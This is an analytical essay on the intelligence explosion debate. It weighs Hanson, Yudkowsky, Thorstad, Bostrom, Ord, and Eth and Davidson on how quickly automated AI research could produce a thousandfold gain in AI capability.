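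Hanson opened the debate with a made-up company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that help to improve one another, and it plans to keep improving them in private until it can undercut most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He thought the case for a self-improving AI project depended on much the same claim.

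The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. He led a skilled team that worked on the idea for years and in 1968 showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group could ever get far ahead by using tools to improve tools, this seemed like the time. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools hadn't made the team radically productive even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have made much difference. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community that builds and uses the tools.

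In 2010 Hanson made the same point about cities. The land in and around New York was worth about $28 trillion in 2006, mostly because people want to be near the other people there, but nobody deeply understands why the city works so well. Someone who discovered a complete theory of cities could in principle build a vastly better one and use the profits to take over the world. Nobody worries about this, because a city works well when people get many details right, and no single theory supplies those. Hanson thinks minds are similar. Their parts depend on one another in complicated ways, so he expects them to improve gradually.

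Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not changed the human brain. He compared them to an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Suppose running the compiler on its own code makes it 20 percent faster. It can then search for more improvements in the same time, but even on generous assumptions the total gain rises to 24 percent, then 24.8 percent, and levels off near 25 percent. A word processor helps with typing and rearranging, but most of the work of writing happens in parts of the brain it doesn't affect. A tool that seems to make a writer 20 percent more productive might add only 2 percent to the kind of thinking that leads to better tools.

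The second part of Yudkowsky's reply concedes more to Hanson. Engelbart's team relied on the outside world for nearly all the progress it used, including its chips and electricity. If a group produces only 1 percent of the progress it depends on, becoming 50 percent better at its own work speeds up the whole by half a percent. Yudkowsky concluded that a fast local takeoff has to include as many as possible of the processes that drive it in the self-improvement loop. This is close to Hanson's view of why small groups don't pull ahead. The two men disagreed about whether an AI could escape this limit by doing the outside world's intellectual work itself.

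Hanson wasn't satisfied with the distinction between tools and brains. He argued that many past innovations had let people deliberately change something they previously had to take as given, and that each made further changes possible, so he saw no reason to reserve the word "recursive" for changes to mental architecture. He also doubted that an office worker with modern computers was only 10 percent more productive than one in 1950, particularly at making better computer tools. But Yudkowsky's argument depends on how much of the gain goes back into making further gains, which office productivity doesn't measure.

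### What earlier jumps in growth suggest

Hanson's other evidence came from economic history. He counted three events in the last few million years that had suddenly and lastingly raised the growth rate of human capacities: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Dozens of other factors had no such effect. He drew three lessons, which he called a "useful, if weak" guide. Such events are very rare. They seem to have happened mainly because people found better ways to spread innovations. And the gains have gone to a wider group each time. Chimpanzees couldn't copy early humans at all, but countries that industrialised second or third still did very well.

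Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's account against the historical record. If changes to the design process matter most, the biggest accelerations should line up with events such as the origins of sex, writing and science. He found a poor match. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote did little to improve crops. Scientific thinking had appeared in many places before the industrial era without being especially useful. Hanson suspected that industry took off once the economy was large and dense enough to support networks of specialists.

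Yudkowsky answered that populations and economies are bad measures of how fast designs improve. A new kind of wolf might burn 10 percent more energy to be 20 percent better at hunting. It would replace the old kind, but the same supply of prey would then support fewer wolves, so the population would fall. Farming mattered, in his view, because it fed perhaps a hundred times as many brains and let some of them specialise. But the brain stayed the same in every era on Hanson's list after the first, so those eras couldn't show what would happen when people began improving it.

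That is a fair reason not to extrapolate Hanson's series, but it leaves very little history to support any other prediction. Yudkowsky's comparison class has two members, the origin of life and the origin of human minds. Hanson told him that if he couldn't connect his concepts to the historical record, he had better have some other data. Hanson's three events are also a weak basis for a forecast, and I. J. Good's mechanism could be unlike any of them.

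### Knowledge or design?

By 2011 Hanson thought the debate came down to how many powerful insights about the design of minds remained to be found. If there were several large ones, a team that found the first might build an AI that found the second before anyone else could. He expected such large insights to be rare. Studies of innovation find that most of its value comes from many small improvements, and older AI researchers told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones.

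Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued about Eurisko, a program that seemed to bear on this. Douglas Lenat built it in the 1980s to improve its own rules of thumb, including its rules for finding new rules. It won a war-game championship without having played a human before, then ran out of useful changes to make. Yudkowsky thought it stalled because it lacked insight, while Lenat thought it didn't know enough. Lenat went on to start Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand, with the aim that a machine could eventually learn the rest by reading. Hanson found Lenat's explanation plausible. Yudkowsky proposed replacing all the English words in the program with random labels to see what it could still do. A chess computer would play just as well afterwards, but he thought the test would show that Cyc knew almost nothing about the real world.

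Later language models don't fully support either Hanson or Yudkowsky. Their ability depends heavily on an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson would have expected. But a fairly simple general method extracts the knowledge from that writing without anyone entering it by hand, which fits Yudkowsky's view that intelligence is about being able to learn many things. This also weakens the step from Hanson's premise to his conclusion, because although a whole civilisation may have to build up the knowledge, one company can then train a single system on most of what that civilisation has published. Hanson's argument is now more convincing about chips, electricity and experimental results, which are harder to acquire this way, than about knowledge.

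Hanson was also arguing against a gain much larger than a thousandfold. He took Yudkowsky to be predicting that an AI would grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, from less than one person's capacity to more than the whole world's. Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude before it could build things atom by atom, and more after that. A thousandfold gain is three orders of magnitude, near the bottom of that range.

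Hanson's argument is hardly an objection to a thousandfold gain if the gain doesn't have to belong to one system. If his emulation economy doubled every month, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten months, with the gain spread over many firms and minds.

### Thorstad's burden of proof

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues against a bolder claim than Hanson did. The claim is that self-improving machines will gain general intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the claimed growth.

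Thorstad's first reason is that growth this fast, kept up for this long, is so unusual that anyone who predicts it needs strong evidence, and showing that it is physically possible isn't enough. He uses population growth as an example of how badly extrapolation can go. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 fitted that kind of acceleration with a curve that reached infinity in 2026. The population is now about 8 billion, and demographers expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

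The lesson is sound, though it is a stronger argument against infinite growth than against a large finite gain. Thorstad notes that a quantity that doubles every two years grows a thousandfold in twenty. That requires no acceleration, and computer hardware has already done it more than once. Thorstad also seems to have become a little more cautious over time. *Against the singularity hypothesis* called the growth assumptions "implausible" as a working paper (Thorstad 2022), but the published version calls them "undersupported".

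### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas run out, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, while growth in crop yields slowed by 15 percent. He argues that clever machines would face the same difficulty, because the shortage of easy discoveries is a feature of the problem, whoever is working on it.

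The main evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They begin with a simple identity:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* (2017) summarises a study of research productivity in the United States economy as a whole and in particular fields, including computers, agriculture and medicine. Research productivity here is the growth rate of something that research improves, such as the number of transistors on a chip, divided by the effective number of researchers. That number is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. A fall in research productivity means that each researcher is producing less growth than before, and the study found a fall in nearly every case it covered.

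Chips are a clear example of falling research productivity. Their density kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline at 6.8 percent a year, which halves a researcher's productivity about every ten years.

A field can make steady exponential progress while its research productivity collapses, because its growth rate is the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each contributes. If the industry has 18 times as many researchers and each contributes an eighteenth as much growth, the growth rate is unchanged. With the 1971 workforce and 2014's productivity, a doubling would have taken 36 years.

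Van Reenen (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, adds that research productivity in semiconductors may have fallen so fast because research effort rose so sharply. Each advance uses up an idea, so an industry that moves faster reaches the hard ideas sooner. The relevant measure is therefore how much harder each doubling is than the one before, regardless of how many years it takes. From 1971 to 2014, chip density doubled about 21 or 22 times while the research effort per doubling rose eighteenfold, so each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the last.

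### Why falling productivity need not slow things down

A 14 percent rise in difficulty per doubling is a serious burden if the number of researchers stays the same, but it may matter much less if the thing that is improving also does the research. *Why AI may not foom*, a 2012 post on the LessWrong forum that argues for a slow takeoff, sorts possible improvements into tiers, each of which doubles the quality of an AI's software. An AI that is twice as capable gets through research twice as fast. The doublings therefore come at a steady pace if each tier takes twice as much work as the last, slow down if it takes more, and speed up if it takes less. For chips, difficulty rose by 14 percent per doubling, well below the 100 percent needed to stop growth from accelerating.

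The table applies this to ten more doublings of chip density, a thousandfold gain, starting from a point where one doubling takes two years.

| Research workforce | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|
| Stays the same size | 39 years |
| Grows about 7 percent a year, as it did historically | 20 years |
| Doubles with each doubling of density, but twice the workforce is only 1.4 times as fast | 7.7 years |
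| Doubles with each doubling of density, and twice the workforce is twice as fast | 4.7 years |

Growth accelerates even in the third row, which includes an allowance for researchers duplicating one another's work and a matching re-estimate of the rise in difficulty. The main reply to Thorstad's second reason is that falling returns to each researcher don't prevent acceleration if the number of researchers grows fast enough. The number of human researchers grows slowly because people take decades to raise and train, but AI researchers could multiply as fast as their makers add chips or make the software more efficient.

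The same post's forecast depends heavily on its starting figures. In its scenario, somebody builds an AI equal to the entire AI research community in 2080, after eighty years of research. Each year, the AI adds one year's worth of progress to the existing eighty. That is growth of 1.25 percent, so software quality takes about 55 years to double. But the calculation treats eighty years of research as eighty equal steps. If human researchers had been doubling the software's efficiency every year or two, as they have recently, an AI that matched them would start at that pace. By the post's own account, four times the hardware would also make the AI improve itself four times as fast. By the same formula, a thousand times the hardware would cut the 55 years to about three weeks.

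This arithmetic doesn't show that difficulty in AI research rises as slowly as it did in chips. It could rise much faster, since drugs and crops had very different histories. Bloom and colleagues' finding establishes that each step takes some extra effort, which nearly everyone in the debate already accepts. Whether growth speeds up depends on how much extra effort each step takes in AI research.

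### Bottlenecks and physical limits

In the bottom row of the table, the tenth doubling would take about five days, but no company can design a new generation of chips and build a factory for it that quickly.

Thorstad's third reason is that growth tends to run into an obstacle of this sort. He relies on the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, by which speeding up nine-tenths of a process, however much, makes the whole at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories, specialised equipment and a lot of energy. He thinks people may well speed all these up, but not by thousands of times overnight. Software can be slow to improve too. According to *Why AI may not foom*, some thirty years of compiler research up to 2001 made typical programs only three to eight times faster, perhaps because a compiler has to handle so many kinds of program. Chips improved far more over the same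 period.

This seems to me a stronger objection than the shortage of ideas, because adding researchers doesn't remove it. But Thorstad overstates it when he goes from saying that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth to saying that one would be enough to "halt an intelligence explosion". If a bottleneck limited a field to ten times its usual speed, the field could still do twenty years of work in two. The objection is also weaker when a new generation doesn't need a new factory, as when researchers find a way to run a model on less computation.

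His fourth reason is that physical growth eventually meets physical limits. Engineers can push only so much power through a circuit before it overheats, a new chip plant costs billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These limits on chips are real, but they count against a thousandfold gain only if they would stop growth before it got that far, and Thorstad doesn't try to estimate where growth would stop. Throughput can also increase through buying more chips or improving software, even if transistors stop shrinking.

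### Does intelligence keep up with the hardware?

The fifth reason is that intelligence does not grow in step with computing power. Unlike the others, it applies even if computing power grows rapidly. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power rose exponentially while performance rose at best linearly. He adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which he doubts anyone wants to claim.

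Linear growth on one scale can be exponential growth on another, though. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so if the player's rating rises steadily, those odds grow exponentially. Which scale measures intelligence is partly a matter of choice, and neither scale shows what the system can now do that it couldn't do before.

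Thorstad asked his opponents to name a plausible measure of ability that had grown exponentially, and wrote that nobody had named one. The evaluation group METR has since offered the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. This length has grown roughly exponentially for several years. It is debatable whether it tracks intelligence in Thorstad's sense, but it is the kind of candidate he asked for.

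This fifth reason matters most for the claim about a thousandfold gain in thinking. A mind could do a thousand times as much thinking and be only modestly more able, so the reason would apply even if the gain came tomorrow. His points about ideas, bottlenecks and physics concern how soon the gain could come.

### His criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

The philosopher David Chalmers defended an intelligence explosion in 2010 with what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His main evidence was that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to an enormous difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

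Thorstad replies that Turing is a single data point, and an unusually favourable one, because he worked when easy discoveries still remained. The example can't show that the thesis would hold through many rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad also says that Chalmers switches between intelligence and skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both objections seem right. The example shows that small differences between designers sometimes matter a great deal, but not that they always do.

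Bostrom's argument is more detailed. He writes the rate at which a machine's intelligence changes as a fraction:

rate of change = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled design effort that goes into the machine. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose the machine does its own design work, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. The growth exponent is then 1 if recalcitrance is constant, and 2 if recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. Thorstad quotes the version with an exponent of 2, in which intelligence has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

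Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers might quickly streamline the first brain emulation, feed an AI a much larger library, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad accepts that these could happen, but sees no reason to think the gains would continue until the machine far surpassed people. Humanity has long had the Library of Congress without seeing gains on that scale. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might be enough, or that an AI might cross a threshold after which it could reason about its own improvement. Thorstad says these suggestions restate the hope for rapid improvement without adding evidence for it.

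Bostrom derived the 1/*I* by supposing that the capacity of AI systems had been doubling every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's Law plus software advances, while the effort behind it stayed about constant. Thorstad objects that intelligence has not kept pace with hardware, and that the effort wasn't constant, since Bloom and colleagues found that it rose eighteenfold. He concludes that hardware gains have become more recalcitrant, and that Bostrom's model would then not produce even exponential growth.

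The second half of Thorstad's criticism doesn't work as he states it. Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more *unit*, but the eighteenfold rise is in the effort needed for one more *doubling*, and a doubling in 2014 added vastly more transistors than a doubling in 1971. Density rose about three-million-fold between those years, so the effort per unit of density fell by a factor of more than 150,000. If density were what mattered, the chip figures would give Bostrom's model a growth exponent of about 1.8, not far short of his 2 and well above the 1 at which growth starts to accelerate. Thorstad's conclusion therefore rests almost entirely on his other objection, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. That objection, if correct, is enough to defeat Bostrom's use of Moore's Law, but the falling productivity of chip researchers adds little support for Thorstad's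 conclusion.

Defenders of the hypothesis have also proposed a weaker version of it. *Rebooting the singularity*, a philosophical reply to recent critics, argues that this version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. It also develops a mathematical model of when the stronger kind of growth would occur. Falling back on the weaker version is reasonable for someone whose concern is safety, but it doesn't help to show that a thousandfold gain would be quick.

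### What 2026 has changed

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi made the most confident sceptical case. He wrote that there had been "exactly zero instances" of the process Good described sixty years earlier. By his account, experiments in self-improvement gave modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off. He also wrote that human researchers had conceived every major advance in the design of AI systems, and that models had improved along a smooth curve with no sign of acceleration.

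Parts of this were out of date within a year. AI systems now contribute a great deal to developing their successors. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Progress has also departed from its smooth trend. In November 2026, METR calculated from OpenAI's data that a standard measure of how well base models predict text had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

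One of El Louadi's arguments was weak when he made it. He reported that yearly spending on AI research had risen from $52 billion to $250 billion while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had shrunk from 16.1 points to 3.6. Scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit, regardless of how the underlying ability is changing.

His claim about autonomy has held up better. Claude did that work under human supervision, and OpenAI still describes a fully automated AI researcher as a goal for 2028. No system has yet improved itself over repeated rounds without human involvement. Thorstad's demand for evidence of *sustained* acceleration also stands, because less than a year of faster progress can't show that it will last through ten doublings. Hanson's expectation that nobody would pull far ahead has been right so far. Three American companies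 have models of similar strength, and the best downloadable models are some months behind.

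## The case for fast growth through automated AI research

Many of the obstacles on Thorstad's list concern hardware. A newer argument for fast growth avoids them because it requires no new hardware. Suppose AI systems can do every part of AI research, and their owner never adds another chip. If the AIs find a way to do the same thinking with half the computation, the owner can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and all of them can look for the next efficiency gain.

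Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out this argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress. They use "software" to mean everything apart from hardware that makes an AI better, including training methods, data and the tools around a model.

The first automated workforce could be large, because training an AI takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the computers needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, and they expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. These counts overstate the workforce if an AI needs much longer than a person to do the same work. If it needs thousands of seconds of thought to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies do the work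 of only a few thousand experts.

In their simplest illustration, AIs write research papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. Each later doubling takes more papers. If the next two doublings take six papers and then eighteen, the three doublings last two months, three months, and four and a half months, so progress slows down. If they take three papers and then four and a half, the doublings last two months, six weeks, and about five weeks, and if that pattern continues, the whole endless series fits into eight months.

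The two cases fall on either side of the break-even point, where each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. A thousandfold gain takes nearly 19 years in the first case and about seven and a half months in the second.

### Where the growth exponent comes from

The philosopher Toby Ord gives the general version in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. It starts from a formula that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe the growth of technology:

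d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

For AI, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *L* is research labour, and *δ* is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work or getting in one another's way. If *λ* is 0.6, twice as many researchers get only 1.5 times as much done. The exponent *β*, which is above zero, describes how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises. Bloom and colleagues' figures on falling research productivity are evidence that this happens in most fields.

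With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − *β*. That is below 1, so progress is slower than exponential. Jones suggested that technology had nonetheless grown exponentially because it supported an exponentially growing population, which supplied more researchers.

AI can supply them much faster. Once AIs do all the research, the amount of labour is the available computing power, *C*, multiplied by how efficiently the AIs use it:

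*L* = *C* × *A*

Substituting this into Jones's formula gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

If *C* stays fixed, the growth exponent is 1 + *λ* − *β*. The 1 is there because a good idea typically improves efficiency by a percentage, so it adds more when efficiency is already high. The *λ* comes from the extra researchers that greater efficiency makes possible, and the −*β* from the growing difficulty of their work. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long as the one before, so growth accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*.

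These papers use the letter *r* for different quantities. Ord uses it for the growth exponent, 1 + *λ* − *β*. Eth and Davidson use it for the number of times software doubles when total research to date doubles, which is *λ*/*β* in Ord's symbols. Both have the same threshold, because each is above 1 exactly when *λ* is greater than *β*, but away from the threshold their values can be quite different.

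Eth and Davidson work through two cases in which software initially takes one month to double, ignoring duplicated work. When their *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, and Ord's exponent is 0.57. Software improves about thirtyfold in the first ten months but takes four and a half years to improve a thousandfold. When their *r* is 3, each doubling takes 37 percent less time than the last, Ord's exponent is 1.67, and a thousandfold gain takes less than three months.

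### How long ten doublings take

The table shows how long a thousandfold gain in efficiency (ten doublings) takes for three values of Ord's growth exponent, depending on how long the first doubling takes.

| Growth exponent | Total, in first-doubling times | If the first takes six months | If the first takes one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20.2 | 10.1 years | 20 months |
| 1.0 | 10 | 5 years | 10 months |
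| 1.2 | 5.8 | 2.9 years | 5.8 months |

Eth and Davidson estimated that efficiency had been doubling every six months under human researchers, and they guessed that automation might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling takes six months, no row of the table shows a hard takeoff, even with an exponent of 1.2. If it takes one month, the gain takes less than a year in two of the three rows.

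The starting pace can matter more than whether the exponent is above or below 1. A process that starts at one month per doubling and gradually slows down reaches a thousandfold gain in 20 months, while one that starts at six months per doubling and speeds up takes 35. The accelerating process's tenth doubling takes 52 days, and the formula gives infinite efficiency about a year after its thousandfold gain. It would eventually overtake the slowing process, but only beyond the thousandfold range the claim is about.

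### Davidson's forecast

Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to quantify this growth in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Their simulation begins when an AI company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AIs that each think at 30 times human speed, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. They assume that the company's computing power stays constant from then on and that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe.

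Research needs experiments as well as labour, and the company has no more chips to run them on, so 900 times the labour produces less than 900 times the progress. In one of their calculations, Davidson and Houlden give labour and experiments equal weight. Thinking 30 times faster then speeds up progress by the square root of 30, or about 5.5 times. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up only 2.8 times, because they also duplicate one another's work. Together, the two make progress about 15 times faster. In this calculation, the faster thinking speeds up progress about twice as much as the extra researchers do, although both add the same throughput.

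Other methods, mostly based on asking AI researchers, gave speedups in software progress of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They chose a fairly low figure because weaker AIs may already have made the easier discoveries.

They combined this with ranges for the other unknowns and ran the simulation many times. The table shows how likely they thought the company was to make several years' worth of AI progress in a short time. A year's worth is what the field recently achieved in a year through better software and more hardware combined.

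| Progress, in years at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

In the simulation, the company starts with AI systems that already match its researchers, and it is somewhat more likely than not to make a leap in one year about as large as the one from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, which took three years. Davidson and Houlden don't expect thirty years of progress in one year without a completely new approach to AI. They fall between those who expect hardly any acceleration and those, like Bostrom, who find a transition of days or weeks plausible.

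Their version of *r* ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. To get the median, they started with a measured value of 1.4 and raised it to about 4, mainly because better training also makes AIs more capable. They then lowered it to 1.2, mainly because the chips in their scenario stay fixed. Because these adjustments are so large, the median is mostly a matter of judgement.

They also had to guess how far software could improve before it reached a limit, and they put it at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. That range is based partly on estimates that a human brain uses about 10²⁴ operations in thirty years of learning and that the first AI able to automate AI research might need 10²⁸ operations of training. The rest of the range comes from guesses about how much better than a brain a learning system could be. A thousandfold gain is three orders of magnitude, so it wouldn't reach even the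 lowest of these limits. The limits matter more in the simulation, where returns get steadily worse as software approaches them.

Davidson and Houlden's median values correspond to a growth exponent of only about 1.05 in Ord's notation, so progress hardly accelerates over ten doublings. They count any improvement that helps research as much as having twice as many copies as a doubling, and by that measure software had been doubling every three months. An eightfold speedup cuts that to 11 days. Ten doublings then take about 100 days, compared with 114 if each took as long as the first.

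The feedback still matters, because it offsets the growing difficulty of the research. If the company's effective workforce stayed the same after the first day, ten doublings would take about nine months. But the initial jump matters more. Without it, the same feedback would take over two years to produce a thousandfold gain. With a twofold jump, it would take just under 13 months, and with a 32-fold jump, less than four weeks.

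The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much difference the first automated researchers would make, and the evidence for that is thin. In one of the underlying surveys, five AI researchers gave estimates of the speed-up in overall AI progress that ranged from 2 to 20 times. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

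### Experiments, data and chips

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here too. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, labour can make up for missing experiments without limit. If labour and experiments have equal weight, a thousand times as much labour always gives about 32 times as much research input, however few chips there are. In a real company, most of the AI researchers might be waiting for the same chips, and adding more researchers would then achieve almost nothing.

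Eth and Davidson answer that a large workforce could get more out of each experiment. AIs could look for mistakes before a run starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and use smaller models to predict how larger ones will behave. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. Better efficiency also reduces the computation each experiment needs, so a fixed set of chips can run more of them over time. These replies make a complete halt unlikely, but they don't show that experiments will speed up as much as the researchers do.

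Another difficulty is that some improvements may work only at larger scales. Researchers' computing power has grown steadily, and each increase may have made new discoveries easy to find. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) grants that progress might be half as fast with fixed training compute, which would halve Eth and Davidson's *r* and could "very plausibly" block a software intelligence explosion.

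Halving Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 would lower Ord's exponent from 1.05 to 0.8. This is a harsh test because their median already includes a discount for fixed hardware. Even at 0.8, a thousandfold gain would take about seven and a half months if the first doubling took 11 days. Growth too weak to count as an explosion could therefore still produce a hard takeoff over this range.

The paper is mainly about data. An AI understands today's methods partly because people have written millions of tutorials, blog posts and programs that use them. When an AI invents a new method, no such material exists yet, and current AIs learn poorly from a few examples. An AI could therefore match people at today's research and then fall behind them once its own discoveries had changed the field. Producing training data of better than human quality is also harder than collecting data from human experts.

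Forethought argues that these handicaps would slow progress without preventing it from accelerating. If every doubling took 50 percent longer, doublings that would have become shorter over time still would. The median of 100 days would become 150. The argument is sound if the handicap stays the same size, but if each new method were harder to teach than the last, that would raise *β* and so lower the growth exponent.

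AIs could also design better chips and eventually help build the factories that make them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself. It puts the chance at 65 percent for improving chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model how such loops reinforce one another in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Advances in one field help research in others, and a richer economy can pay for more research. In their simple simulation, growth reaches infinity within six years if AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work elsewhere. But the loops most likely to accelerate also take the longest to complete. A change to software can be in use within weeks or months, while a new generation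 of chip-making equipment can take a decade or more.

### Why the curve need not reach infinity

All these equations assume that an improvement contributes to research immediately. They leave out the generation time (the length of each round of improvement), which Ord thinks earlier models neglected.

He illustrates its importance with a series of shrinking doublings that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 and Yudkowsky used in 1996. Each round only doubles computer speed, but the rounds last two years, one year, half a year and so on. Speed reaches infinity after four years because the rounds shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into that time.

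If every round took two years, the same doublings would produce ordinary exponential growth, with a thousandfold gain in twenty years. Now suppose the rounds halve as in Solomonoff's series but never take less than three months. A thousandfold gain then takes five and a quarter years instead of four. Any such minimum prevents the curve from reaching infinity at a finite date, but it sometimes delays the first ten doublings only modestly.

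A minimum generation time rules out a vertical asymptote, the point where a curve shoots up to infinity. Only a finite number of rounds can fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite. Ord proves that the curve can reach infinity only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and their gains add up to an infinite amount.

The first condition requires more than ever-shorter rounds. If the rounds last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, they become arbitrarily short, but their total time still grows without limit, so even an enormous gain per round would not produce an asymptote. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, the same small gain in every round is enough to produce one.

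Growth can still be much faster than exponential when each round takes the same time. Suppose that a system adds the square of its present capability in every round. Starting from 1, its capability goes to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806, so a thousandfold gain takes four rounds. Without the delay between rounds, growth would follow d*A*/d*t* = *A*², and capability would pass 1,000 just before the end of the first round and reach infinity at the end of it. With the delay, each percentage gain is larger than the last, so capability eventually exceeds any exponential, but it is finite at every date.

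An accelerating growth rate is therefore not evidence of an approaching asymptote. A measure that grew by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third and so on would pass a thousandfold in the fourteenth month without becoming infinite. Ord also points out that measurements over a limited period can't settle whether growth will become infinite, because that depends on the whole curve.

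Training a new model from scratch, which took about three months in 2025, is the clearest example of a long round for today's AI. Davidson examined this in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If it learns to train an equally good model with half the computation, it can finish in half the time instead of training a better model.

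Davidson's central estimate at the time was that software had to double about five times before progress became twice as fast. If one more doubling is used to halve the training time, the total rises to six, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

That result assumes training has already become shorter by the time AIs take over the research. In a second model, the first fully automated researchers arrive while training still takes 100 days, and the explosion lasts about three times as long as it would if improvements took effect immediately. In one case the model reaches infinity after 16 months instead of five. Davidson concluded that an explosion was unlikely to finish in under ten months if training took about three months at the start. An explosion that fast would be much more plausible if training initially took a month or less, or if methods that don't require retraining produced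 large gains.

This affects the forecast Davidson made with Houlden later that year. Their median estimate for ten doublings is a hundred days, hardly longer than one three-month training run. Either most of the gain would have to come from changes that don't require a new model, such as better tools or more efficient ways to run the existing one, or training runs would have to be much shorter by then. When Davidson and Houlden tested the effect of retraining, their results barely changed, but in that version of their forecasting model, training runs get shorter in step with the acceleration of research.

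Ord expects the generation time to hit a minimum above zero. He suggests that it may be good policy to require leading AI companies to report how long their training rounds take.

None of this makes fast growth unlikely. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speedup could be dangerous, since each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. If efficiency would double every six months without the speedup, a thousandfold gain would take six months instead of five years, and growth would still be exponential.

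### More workers or better minds?

Ord says that when *A* stands for efficiency, the model describes an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a "labour explosion", rather than a true intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson's AIs that write papers are an example. After ten doublings, about a thousand of them run on the original chips, but each still writes one paper a month and is no cleverer than the first.

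The model therefore supports only the first step of the claim, that a thousandfold gain in thinking could come quickly. It can't show the second, that the extra thinking would change what a mind can do, because it assumes the minds stay the same.

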